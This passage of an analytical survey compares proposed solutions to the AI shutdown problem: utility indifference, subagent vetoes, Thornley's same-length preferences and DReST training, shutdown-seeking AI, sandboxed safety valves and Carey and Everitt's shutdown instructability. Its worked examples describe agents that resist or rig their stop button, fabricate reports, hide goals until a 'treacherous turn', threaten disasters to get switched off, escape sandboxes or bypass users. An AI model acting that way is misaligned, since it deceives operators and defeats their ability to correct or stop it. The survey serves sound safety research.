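The first subagent would slightly prefer the software that ignores the button, but the second vetoes it because doing nothing scores far better on the shutdown function. Both gain from the software that obeys the button, so they can agree on it. This design doesn't compensate the agent for a bad shutdown, so the penalty that the 2015 adjustment cancelled counts in full. The default action works much like Holtman's floor, since the second subagent has reason to veto only options worse than the default.

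### Objections to the two-subagent design

The example works only because doing nothing scores badly on the shutdown function. If doing nothing got the best possible score, the shutdown subagent would veto everything and the agent would never start work, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. They need a default that is safe by human standards but still leaves room for a better shutdown score. One commenter thinks finding one is almost certainly as hard as the original problem.

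Another commenter worried that the veto would block investment. Suppose an action loses 1 point now and gains 10 points in every later step. The second subagent is sure that a shutdown comes next, so it counts only the loss. The reply was that this depends on the shutdown function, which does not have to count those points. That is correct, but it makes the design depend even more on a shutdown function that nobody knows how to write.

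The subagents' mistaken beliefs could also cause losses, because an agent that treats the button as independent of the people who press it will take bets that a better-informed agent can exploit. The proposal's defender accepted that corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. The defender suggested adding a third subagent with ordinary beliefs to correct the odds, but did not know whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button.

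The most serious objection is that the agent might cut people off from the button. Both subagents have bet everything on the state of the button, so both want an accurate reading of it. As one commenter observed, people can spoil a reading by cutting the wires or standing in front of the camera, but neither subagent believes that people can press the button. Both would therefore be happy to see it in a vault, surrounded by sensors, with no humans nearby. The agent wouldn't be trying to prevent a press, but nobody could press the button. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their agent has no reason to maintain the button or protect its operators, and that if its actions killed them as a side effect, it wouldn't particularly care. The second requirement concerns incentives, so a design can satisfy its wording and still leave the operators unable to press the button.

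The design is also hard to extend. For a button that people might press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell suggest one subagent for each possible time. Richer instructions would need many more subagents, each with a veto. If 1,000 subagents each independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a plan, the chance that all of them accepted it would be about 1 in 23,000.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

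Thornley's proposal starts from his Second Theorem, according to which a useful agent with complete preferences will almost always care when it shuts down. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a forum post written after discussions with the philosopher Sami Petersen, explains the difficulty in terms of effort. Operators want the fact-finder to make an effort to get four facts instead of three, but not to hasten or delay its shutdown. The theorem showed that exact indifference can't produce this pattern, so the agent must have no preference between early and late shutdown without being indifferent between them.

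In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a history of what the agent does and what happens to it, and its length is the time until shutdown. The fact-finder may prefer a trajectory with four facts to one with three if both are the same length. It has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, even if one contains a hundred facts and the other none.

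An agent that lacks a preference between outcomes still needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In an earlier post, Thornley adds a rule he calls Timestep Dominance. The agent compares two options separately for each time at which it might shut down. If one is at least as good for every time and better for some, the agent doesn't choose the other.

This example uses his utilities and invented probabilities. The agent earns 1 point in the first step and 2 in the second if it is still running. It can leave the button alone, which gives a 90% chance of shutdown after the first step, or spend the first step blocking the button, which forfeits that step's point and cuts the chance of shutdown to 10%.

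| | Total if shut down after step 1 | Total if shut down after step 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser blocks the button, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two options within each column and leaves the button alone, because that is better in both columns. It gives no weight to blocking making the better column more likely. In the 2025 paper, Thornley proves that same-length preferences, together with other conditions, produce an agent that ignores the probabilities of different lengths, and he argues that such an agent is still useful.

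### Swapping one world for another

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a way around missing preferences that Petersen named trammelling. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a press, a 20% chance of no press with three facts, and a 30% chance of no press with four. The agent arranges a press in the cases that would have ended with three facts, and prevents one in an equal number of cases where the operators would have pressed. The chance of a press is still 50%, but every case without a press now ends with four facts. The agent improves its prospects without any preference about shutdown, and it overrules its operators 40% of the time.

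In a reply to the post, Thornley argues that this won't make his agents resist shutdown. Trammelling can turn a missing preference into a preference, but it can't reverse an existing one. If resisting shutdown always has some downside for an agent, the agent already prefers not to resist.

The reply works for an agent that accepts a loss to block its button, as in the table above. It is less clear that it works for the swap, which improves the column for late shutdowns rather than worsening it. That depends on how the agent calculates a column. If it averages over the cases in which a late shutdown happens, the coin trick from 2015 returns, because an arm that presses the button after bad news leaves only good news in that column. The comparison would have to hold the time of shutdown fixed by intervention, as Wentworth and Lorell's subagents do. The post also suggests that causality may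 be the key.

The assumption that resistance always takes effort has another weakness, because the construction agent saved effort by writing software that ignored the button. Thornley's agent doesn't care whether such software makes a long history more likely, so it has a reason to leave out the shutdown code if that is quicker. Same-length preferences therefore don't obviously satisfy the fourth requirement.

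### Training agents to be neutral

Unlike Holtman's agent, this one has a training method. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", or DReST, which gives the agent a lower reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length.

Suppose an agent plays a game four times, choosing a long or short version each time. It earns 1 point per game for doing as well as possible in the time it has, but that reward shrinks by a tenth for each earlier game of the same length. If it always chooses the long game, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44 points. If it plays two long games and two short ones, it earns 3.8. An agent that can't remember the earlier games does best on average by choosing the length at random and then playing well.

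According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, preferences between histories of the same length should make the agent pursue goals effectively, and the lack of preference between different lengths should stop it from spending resources to influence when it shuts down. For the second aim, *neutrality*, the researchers measure the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. For the first aim, *usefulness*, they divide the coins the agent collects at each length by the most it could have collected at that length, then average the results, weighted by how often it chooses each length.

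The experiments take place in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, collecting coins. Some squares hold a button that delays the end of the game. Thorstad discusses one in which a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent steps on the button. Suppose that it can reach one coin in two steps and two coins in five. The measures then work out as follows:

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality | Average coins |
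|---|---|---|---|
| Always delays the end, collects both coins | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Delays nine times in ten, always plays well | 1 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Delays half the time, always plays well | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Delays half the time, then collects only one coin | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) used the DReST reward to train deep reinforcement-learning agents in such gridworlds, and Thorstad reports that the agents came close to the maximum on both measures. The team also applied the method to large language models. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a post about the work, describes the aim as training agents to be neutral about when they get shut down.

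High scores show that the reward produces the behaviour it targets, at least on small boards, but they don't directly show that an agent will refuse to give something up to delay its shutdown. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* warns that choosing at random between two outcomes is different from being unwilling to give something up to swap one for the other, and the button problem concerns that unwillingness. Thornley hypothesises that the two go together in artificial agents, as they do in people. A perfectly neutral agent in the gridworld also delays the end of the game half the time. This is harmless when the delay button is part of the game, but operators would not accept it as a response to their own stop button.

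### Is extra time worth nothing?

Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness doesn't show how many coins an agent gives up by being neutral. In the table above, the agent that always delays the end collects 2 coins and the neutral agent averages 1.5, yet both have a perfect score. If the longer game contained 100 coins, the delaying agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5, still with a perfect score. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the longer game.

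Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that either way he is richer if he doesn't pay. This argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Likewise, the neutral agent does as well as it can in whatever time it has, but ignores that it could have more. Thorstad thinks agents should often prefer longer histories, because they can use the time to do good.

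According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which the expected number of coins would measure better. Thorstad sees this as a compromise in which they give up some competence to get the shutdown behaviour they want.

The objection is right about the drawback, but the comparison with taxes goes too far. The tax-dodger is making a mistake by his own standards, since he would rather stay out of jail. Thornley's agent has no preference about how long it runs. This is by design, because an agent that values extra time has a reason to give something up to get it. The drawback matters most where the operators also want the agent to last. If training treated a flat battery as a shutdown, the coffee robot might recharge only half the time. Operators could extend its running time themselves, but they would have to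 foresee each case.

Whether the loss of performance is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without this training. Thorstad's criticism of the theorems leads him to suspect that the risk has been overstated, which makes any loss harder to justify. Someone who can't rule out that an agent has a badly wrong goal would accept a larger loss.

### The designs against the five requirements

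The table adds four designs: utility indifference, Nayebi's ordered rewards, the corrigibility transformation and a shutdown-seeking agent, whose goal is to be switched off.

| Design | 1. Shuts down | 2. Doesn't prevent a press | 3. Doesn't cause a press | 4. Obedient successors | 5. Normal goal otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Yes, proved | Not if it learns other news | No, rigs the coin | No | Yes, but takes bad gambles |
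| Holtman | Yes, proved | If tampering costs output | If tampering costs output | Own code yes, other machines in part | Nearly, but ignores a coming press |
| Wentworth and Lorell | If the subagents keep their bargain | Argued, but may lock the button away | Argued | If the default action is right | Only what both subagents accept |
| Thornley | If resisting costs something | If resisting costs something | If the comparison is causal | Not covered | Yes, but extra time is worth nothing |
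| Nayebi's ordered rewards | Proved in its own game | Proved in its own game | Proved in its own game | Stipulated | Lowest priority |
| Shutdown-seeking agent | Yes | Yes | No, it wants a press | Unclear | Only as a way to earn shutdown |
| Corrigibility transformation | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | By an extension | Claimed |

The first four rows show real progress. The coin trick worked against the 2015 agent, but Holtman's agent no longer gives up too much for gambles. Two designs now give an agent some reason to avoid building unstoppable machines, which no 2015 version did. These improvements address specific failures that Soares and colleagues described, and they probably would not have come about without a precise list.

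People have also used the list to argue about a design, though they haven't agreed. In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a reader asked whether the proposal took account of Holtman's paper. The proposal's defender hadn't seen the paper, and after about an hour's reading decided that Holtman's design didn't work, because before the button is pressed the agent maximises its normal goal and so has no reason to build successors that obey. The reader replied that Holtman's simulations show the opposite, and offered to program any counterexample. The defender gave one in which the agent must start by building either a machine that makes petrol cars forever or one that switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button.

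Both sides seem to be partly right, and because they share a set of requirements and an example, their disagreement can be checked by calculation. In Holtman's simulation, the stoppable line waits for a signal from the agent. To work out its compensating reward, the agent imagines carrying on with its normal goal, where it never sends the signal, so the stoppable line doesn't reduce its reward. The machine in the counterexample watches the button itself, so it would switch to electric cars even in the imagined future and earn half as much from then on. Holtman's agent without the floor therefore does prefer the machine that ignores the button. With the floor, a rough calculation using Holtman's numbers favours the obedient machine, because the other one incurs the penalty in every step for ever. The defender was also less confident about that version.

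The two lines of work first met after more than four years, and only through a comment. Researchers have also used different lists of requirements. Holtman added one, while Wentworth and Lorell use three, as does Thornley. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also states the problem as three conditions: people can safely turn the agent off, the agent neither blocks nor forces the shutdown mechanism, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. Neither that version nor Thornley's covers successors, the hardest item on the 2015 list.

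The conditions in the table also come from different toy worlds. Holtman proves his results for an agent that sees everything, Wentworth and Lorell argue informally about a two-step problem, and Thornley's colleagues measure behaviour on small boards. A "yes" therefore means different things in different rows, so counting the yeses won't identify the best design. Several entries depend on features that the toy world's designer controls, such as the cost of tampering or the score for doing nothing. In the real world those features would vary between situations, and a capable agent could change some of them.

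All three designs in this section keep the agent from interfering with the button by making it disregard how likely a press is. Holtman's agent plans as if no press will come, each of Wentworth and Lorell's subagents takes it as given whether the button will be pressed, and Thornley's agent ignores the probability of a press. This follows fairly directly from the second and third requirements, since an agent that plans around the chance of a press will usually have a reason to change that chance. It also explains why the designs have such similar drawbacks. The agents invest in equipment they won't use, take poor bets about shutdown, or see no value in staying on.

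A better test would run all the designs through the same cases, including the rigged coin, the construction software and the bribe. Holtman published his simulator as open source and has already used it to test versions of the 2015 agent on some of these cases. Researchers could add the other designs, along with cases that the designs' inventors didn't choose.

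## Does the button capture manipulation?

These designs all aim to stop an agent from influencing whether a button is pressed, but corrigibility requires more. Under the second item of the 2015 definition, an agent must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers about anything, even though, according to Soares and colleagues, most utility functions would give it a reason to.

The objection is that the button model has no place for most of this. The operators appear in it only as a number, the chance that they press the button after each thing the agent might do. They have no beliefs, so the agent can't deceive them, and no wishes, so it can't change what they want. Manipulation in the model is an action that lowers the agent's normal utility and shifts the chance of a press. Let *v*(*a*) be the normal utility that the agent expects from action *a* if nobody presses the button. An action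 *m* then counts as manipulation to prevent a press if there is some default action *d* with

*v*(*d*) > *v*(*m*) and P(press; *d*) > P(press; *m*).

As Soares and colleagues warned, this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Suppose there is smoke in the kitchen and the coffee robot's owner reaches for the button. The robot could spend ten seconds explaining that the smoke comes from the toaster. This honest act meets the condition because it delays the coffee and makes a press less likely. A robot with utility indifference wouldn't explain itself in order to prevent a press, because it gives up nothing to change the chance of one.

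Manipulation can also fail to meet the condition, because a lie may take no effort. It can even leave the chance of a press unchanged. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the shutdown problem three theorems* pointed out that an agent could preserve the correct probability by replacing its operators with a random number generator. Suppose the operators pressed the button on the one day in ten when something went wrong. A generator that presses it on a random one day in ten keeps the probability the same, but is 90% likely to do nothing when something goes wrong. Someone agreed in reply that nobody wants agents to keep the chance of shutdown constant in all situations.

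The model covers only manipulation of the button, and describes even that imperfectly. It leaves out deception about anything else, and later work has mostly kept to this narrow meaning of manipulation. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, for example, equates the desired behaviour with "no button manipulation", meaning that the agent turns down opportunities to spend resources on getting the button pushed or unpushed.

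### An inspector that leaves its button alone

Suppose an agent inspects bridges for a city, and its normal utility is the number of reports that the city's engineers accept. In a week it can inspect ten bridges properly, or inspect only five and invent reports on fifteen more. The engineers can't tell invented reports from real ones, so the chance that they press the button is 10% either way. The agent has utility indifference, so it values a press as much as carrying on. The honest plan is worth 10 and the second plan is worth 20, so the agent invents the reports.

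The agent breaks none of the five requirements directly. It shuts down if the engineers press the button, and it has no reason to stop them from pressing it or to provoke them into doing so. It builds no successors. It also pursues its normal goal, as the fifth requirement demands. It invented the reports to serve that goal, so the fifth requirement favours the deception.

A better goal would count bridges inspected instead of reports accepted, but the button is there in case the normal goal is flawed. The button still works, but the engineers no longer know when to press it. Carey and Everitt's later requirement to keep people informed is meant to address this. Nayebi's reward for telling the truth would also count against inventing the reports.

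Indifference can even make deception more attractive, because the threat of shutdown no longer deters the agent. Suppose the invented reports are sloppy, and using them raises the chance of a press from 10% to 60%. An ordinary maximiser that gets nothing after a shutdown expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from honest work and 0.4 × 20 = 8 from inventing reports, so it does the honest work. The indifferent agent still compares 10 with 20, so it invents the reports. Thornley's agent, which compares options separately for each possible time of shutdown, would also invent them if doing so gave a higher score at every one of those times. Neither agent is trying to cause a press, so the third requirement still holds.

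The agent could also change what the engineers want. It might persuade them that a photograph taken from the road is a good enough inspection. They would have no false beliefs about its work but would ask less of it. If the chance of a press stays the same, this appears in the model only as a higher score. Soares and colleagues describe an agent with an incentive to "modify the programmers", but that incentive is to change when they press the button.

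### Removing the reason to manipulate

The best reply to the objection is that Soares and colleagues were studying where the motive for manipulation comes from. They were particularly worried about agents that hide their goals. An agent that maximises *U*, and learns that its programmers intended a different function *U*\*, gains by letting them believe they succeeded. In the worst case, it pursues *U*\* until it is powerful enough to avoid correction and then switches to *U*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". The agent deceives its programmers to avoid correction, so if it lost nothing by being corrected, it would have no reason to hide its goals, and they would not have to predict how it might do so.

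The alternative is to penalise deceptive acts. Suppose the coffee robot knows that its owner meant it to fetch tea. Keeping its present goal is worth 10 to the robot, and a change to tea is worth 2. If she asks what it is aiming for, a successful lie gains it 8 points, so the engineers subtract 20 points for lying. The robot stops lying, but it can still gain the 8 points by any method the penalty doesn't cover. It could fetch tea whenever she is watching, tell her something true that she is bound to misunderstand, or get another machine to answer for it. A more capable robot would find more such methods. If the engineers instead compensate the robot so that a change to tea is also worth 10, it gains nothing by avoiding the change, even with methods they haven't thought of.

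Soares and colleagues would rather not run a search for loopholes at all. They compare penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it works against the heating coil.

The coin-toss result is a good reason to study incentives. An agent that builds an arm to press its button after bad news doesn't lie to anybody, so a penalty for deception wouldn't apply. Building the arm doesn't meet the formal condition for manipulation either. Soares and colleagues found this behaviour by working out what their utility function rewarded, and someone listing forbidden acts in advance would probably have missed it.

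The same result shows how demanding this approach is. The 2015 agent was supposed to have no incentive to interfere with its button, but it still had one. An incentive left by accident can lead an agent to search for loopholes, just like an incentive that designers have tried to outweigh with a penalty. Penalties may be good enough for a weaker system that can manage only obvious lies. The argument against them is strongest for agents that are better than their programmers at finding loopholes.

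If the city's engineers subtract points for invented reports, the inspector has a reason to look for reports that are misleading but don't count as invented, such as last year's measurements with a new date. Soares and colleagues' case for removing motives therefore applies to every kind of deception, but their model removes only the motive to influence whether the button is pressed.

The table shows how loosely influencing a press and deceiving people are connected.

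| Action | Changes the chance of a press? | Deceives the operators? | Do the five requirements allow an incentive for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to prevent a press | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wiring the button to bad news | Yes | No | No |
| Explaining the smoke in order to prevent a press | Yes | No | No |
| Replacing the operators with a random generator | No | Not necessarily | Depends on what counts as preventing a press |
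| Inventing inspection reports | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting its own dangerous fault in order to be switched off | Yes | No | No |

The last row is awkward because a corrigible agent, by definition, helps its operators correct it. Under the third requirement, the agent can't report the fault in order to get them to press the button, though it could still report it for some other reason.

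### Agents that want a press

Thorstad drops the third requirement. In his version of the problem, an agent should shut down when people ask, not try to prevent them from asking, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He applies the first two conditions to situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and he doesn't assume that encouraging a shutdown there is undesirable. This seems right for an agent that discovers it is about to cause a disaster and warns people. But an agent that threatens a disaster so that people will ask it to shut down also meets his first two conditions. Dropping the third requirement allows both the warning and the threat, because both make a shutdown more likely.

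Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make such an AI useful, its designers block it from shutting down until it has done its work. They might lock the button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using the skill on people. The goal therefore works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

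Goldstein and Robinson give two other reasons for choosing this goal. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could, for instance, tell the AI to bring its use of computing power below a threshold, and reward it in training for pressing a button. Second, the goal gives the AI less reason to keep working after it succeeds. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may go on making and counting more. An AI that wants to shut down doesn't have this problem, because while it is still thinking it can be sure that it hasn't shut down, and once it has shut down it can't do anything.

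Soares and colleagues rejected agents that seek shutdown because one that can't reach its button has a reason to make something go wrong so that people will press it. Goldstein and Robinson's first answer, in a draft posted online as *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, was that successful manipulation would do no significant harm to people, because the AI would shut down and its designers could start again with another one.

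Commenters on the draft replied that the harm could come before the shutdown. For a large task, such as automating research into AI safety, failing catastrophically may be much easier than succeeding, and people would shut the AI down either way. One commenter also saw no reason for the AI to stop at threats, since carrying one out would make a shutdown more likely, as long as the AI could still do more harm if left running.

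Another commenter said that an AI with any goal that depends on human behaviour might make threats, and that people should commit to giving in at once to plausible threats from a shutdown-seeking AI. The answer compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, one to get $100 for a staple factory and the other to get switched off. The staple maker has a reason not to make threats, because people will try to switch it off and it would then stop making staples. Switching off the other AI gives it what it wants. People can also be more confident that giving in to the shutdown-seeking AI will end the threat, since it will be off. The commitment therefore seems a poor idea, because it would let the AI reach its goal quickly without doing any work.

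Goldstein and Robinson give a different answer in the published paper. They accept that the AI might behave in annoying or dangerous ways to get people to shut it down, and they treat this as a problem of designing its environment. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, its designers can adjust the next version so that misbehaving is a less effective way to get shut down than doing the job. They also suggest a "slow shutdown", which doesn't quite switch the AI off but leaves it too little computing power to keep manipulating anyone. They argue that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective environment is possible.

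This puts too much of the burden on critics. Designers can learn from a disturbing picture and try again, but they may not get another chance if the AI does something much worse. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using these AIs only to test the development process, then giving deployed AIs other goals. That would limit the danger, but the deployed AIs would not have the tripwire.

A footnote in the draft proposes two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one that the AI wants and a "sad" one that it wants to avoid, so that people could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one. But the AI would then have a reason to stop people from triggering the sad shutdown, which is the original stop-button problem.

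Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, tries to make manipulation unnecessary. He gives the AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't achieve that. The AI runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, inside a second, much stronger one, and the shutdown button is in the space between them. Any ability that would worry the designers should let the AI escape the inner sandbox and reach the button before it can do harm. For manipulation, the designers could set puzzles about what other people are thinking, which would be easier to solve than manipulating a person. They could also set up a public website that triggers a shutdown when anyone visits it, since an AI that could talk people into dangerous things could presumably talk someone into opening a web page.

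If the AI can manipulate people and still can't reach its button, the inner sandbox is too strong. Conitzer accepts that designers may not judge the sandbox's strength correctly for every ability. His informal proof that nobody will ever build a dangerous AI needs four assumptions, which he calls "rather strong". For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to open the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one. That AI must immediately press the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger AIs.

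Both proposals depend on the AI finding it easier to press the button than to make people press it. But the AI does useful work only while the button is out of its reach, and the better the designers guard the button, the more reason the AI has to manipulate people into pressing it. The third requirement, that the AI not want the button pressed, avoids this problem.

Shutdown-seeking also does little to make an AI accept changes to its goals. Goldstein and Robinson say that their AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down. Anyone trying to give it a different goal would therefore have the same problem as the coffee robot's owner when she decides she would rather have tea. Goldstein and Robinson present their approach as a way to make AI safe without making it corrigible.

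### Manipulation for other reasons

The button model explains manipulation meant to cause or prevent correction. An agent that does better if the button is pressed, or if it isn't, has a reason to influence the people who decide, and the larger the difference, the more it will give up to influence them. The same reasoning applies to hiding a goal from people who might change it. This kind of manipulation is important because an agent that conceals its faults to avoid correction also makes its other faults harder to fix.

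The model leaves out manipulation that helps the agent with its ordinary work. The bridge inspector would invent reports even if nobody could switch it off, because the engineers' false beliefs earn it 10 points. The model also can't distinguish honest persuasion from deceit, since it represents only how each changes the chance that someone presses the button.

The method used for the press is also hard to apply to manipulation. A press is a single event, so designers can try to ensure that the agent does equally well with or without it. They could try to do the same for the engineers' beliefs, so that the inspector does equally well whether the engineers think it has checked five bridges or twenty. The inspector would then gain nothing by inventing reports, but it would also have no reason to tell the truth, just as an agent that is indifferent to a press has no reason to keep its button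 working. The alternative is to correct the inspector's goal so that it counts bridges actually inspected. To do that, the engineers would have to know what was wrong with the goal, and the button was meant to protect them from flaws they hadn't found.

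## Does the button capture transparency and repeated correction?

The engineers who trust the bridge inspector's invented reports have no reason to press the button, even though it works. Pressing it would also end their dealings with the inspector, whereas ordinary correction changes a system that keeps running and will need changing again. The five requirements cover neither what the operators know nor what happens after the first correction. Researchers have since built slightly larger models that add one or the other, and these show how much of the research on the button still applies.

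### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds the operator's interests and knowledge to the button model. The agent makes a decision, a human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the agent makes a second decision. The agent counts as shut down only if any agents it has created stop too. The model also includes how good the outcome is for the human, which the 2015 model left out.

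Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that she never asks to stop, or open a new window and carry on if she does.

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

1. *Obedience.* If the human asks for a shutdown, the agent always shuts down. This covers requests that she would not normally make.
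2. *Vigilance.* The agent ensures that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she has seen, she should expect to be better off without it. She may also ask more often than she needs to.
3. *Caution.* Shutting the agent down leaves her, on average, no worse off than some neutral level, which the model sets at zero.

They prove that such an agent never leaves her below the neutral level on average. When she would do better without the agent, she asks it to stop, and it stops. In every other case, letting it carry on is at least as good as stopping it. So she does at least as well as if the agent always stopped, and caution means that always stopping would leave her at or above the neutral level on average.

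An obedient agent without the other two properties gives her no such guarantee. The inspector obeys its button, but its reports keep the engineers from pressing it. Caution matters because an agent can also avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent runs a city's power supply and lets the backup plants close, so that switching the agent off would cause a blackout. Even if the engineers are vigilant and the agent is obedient, nobody will press the button.

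These conditions concern the agent's behaviour and its consequences, while the five requirements concern its incentives. Testers can therefore check the conditions without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything. But the conditions also allow some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer and meanwhile manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. That person is still better off letting the agent run, so a vigilant human need not stop it.

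Vigilance also requires less transparency than it seems to. Suppose an honest version of the inspector is worth 2 to the city in nine weeks out of ten and −10 in the tenth, when its sensors fail. If it reports the failures, the engineers stop it in those weeks, and the city gains 1.8 a week on average. If it reports nothing about its sensors, the engineers can only judge the average week, which is worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Shutdown is worth 0, so they let it run. By Carey and Everitt's definition, the engineers are vigilant in both cases, because the definition covers only whether they respond sensibly to what they have seen, not whether the agent could have shown them more.

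### Old designs with an operator who can be misled

Carey and Everitt use their model to test earlier designs and find that utility indifference leads to a weaker form of shutdown instructability, but only under strong assumptions. One is that an agent that ignores the chance of a button press will keep the human vigilant, which is most of what one would want to prove. Another is that the agent can still obey a shutdown instruction no matter what it has done beforehand.

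They also give a case where utility indifference fails. A human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. If the agent leaves her alone, she asks for one exactly when she wants it. If it manipulates her, she may fail to ask, and the agent earns slightly more under its normal goal. The indifferent agent chooses as if no request will come, so it manipulates her for the extra reward, then obeys any request she still makes. Her average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent always shut down.

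In the same case they test the version of indifference that goes back to Jessica Taylor, in which the agent plans as if something outside the world sets the request. This agent prepares both for a request and for no request, so it avoids building machines that can't stop. It still manipulates the human, because doing so earns it the extra reward if no request comes and doesn't reduce its reward if one does.

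An agent that aims at the human's own values can fail too. In another of their examples, the operator wants one of three things and tells the agent which, but if the agent manipulates her first, she names the next one on the list instead. Manipulation happens to make the outcome slightly better, so the agent manipulates her and corrects for the distortion by giving her the item before the one she names. This works if the agent is right about how she responds. If manipulation doesn't change her answer, the agent delivers the wrong thing and her utility is −2/3. Leaving her alone and doing what she said would have given her 2/3 either way.

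This is a good argument for obedience over good intentions, and Carey and Everitt support it with a theorem about an operator who changes her mind. They prove that an agent serves her at least as well as a shutdown would, under every change in her wishes that leaves her vigilance intact, if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant. An agent that only works out when she would want a shutdown lacks this guarantee, because she might come to want simply to be obeyed.

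Carey and Everitt's own design maximises any reward the developers choose, subject to the three conditions. It is sound by construction, but vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the human. A developer who could write that down could tell the agent to pursue it directly and would need a button much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the operator, using interpretability tools to detect lying, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They expect some of these to fall short, because their theorem requires that vigilance hold with certainty.

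### When the agent and the operator know different things

The off-switch game gave the robot a reason to wait for its owner because she knew what she wanted and the robot didn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the robot and its owner each see things the other can't. It keeps the original game's other favourable assumptions: the robot wants exactly what its owner wants, asking her takes no effort, and she is perfectly rational.

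In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
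| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, the user refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other strategy gives the pair a higher average, so the ideal assistant bypasses its user half the time.

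Communication can fix this. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run it exactly when it fitted, for an average of 2, and the assistant would never have to act alone. Garber and colleagues prove that in this model, when the assistant is fully transparent, meaning it can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best plans.

Partial transparency may make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. The extra digit lets the user and the assistant avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone. Garber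 and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant goes from always asking to almost never asking when it can send one more kind of message.

Garber and colleagues show that extra information can make the assistant ask the user less often, even if she infers nothing from being asked. Such a user can also do worse when she knows more, so an assistant acting only in her interest may have a reason to keep her less informed.

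In the game, the assistant has the same payoffs as the user, so she benefits whenever it stops asking. Operators want a button partly because the assistant's payoffs may differ from the user's. Suppose running the old code on version 2.0 also destroys the user's backups, which makes it worth −10 to her, but the assistant still counts it as −1. If it always asked, she would refuse on both versions and get 0. If it follows its plan of acting alone on the old code, she gets (3 − 10 + 0 + 5)/4 = −0.5. An assistant that asks less often depends more on having the right payoffs.

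When the agent and its operators both have private information, designers also have to decide what the agent should tell its operators. None of the indifference methods gives the agent a reason to tell them anything.

### A courier who changes direction

Carey and Everitt kept the single yes-or-no request. They argue that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, and that each moment in a longer history can be treated as a separate one-step problem. But operators who change an agent's goal want it to keep working. Holtman's car factory already included one such change, and MIRI sees the whole problem as adding one yes-or-no answer to an agent's preferences.

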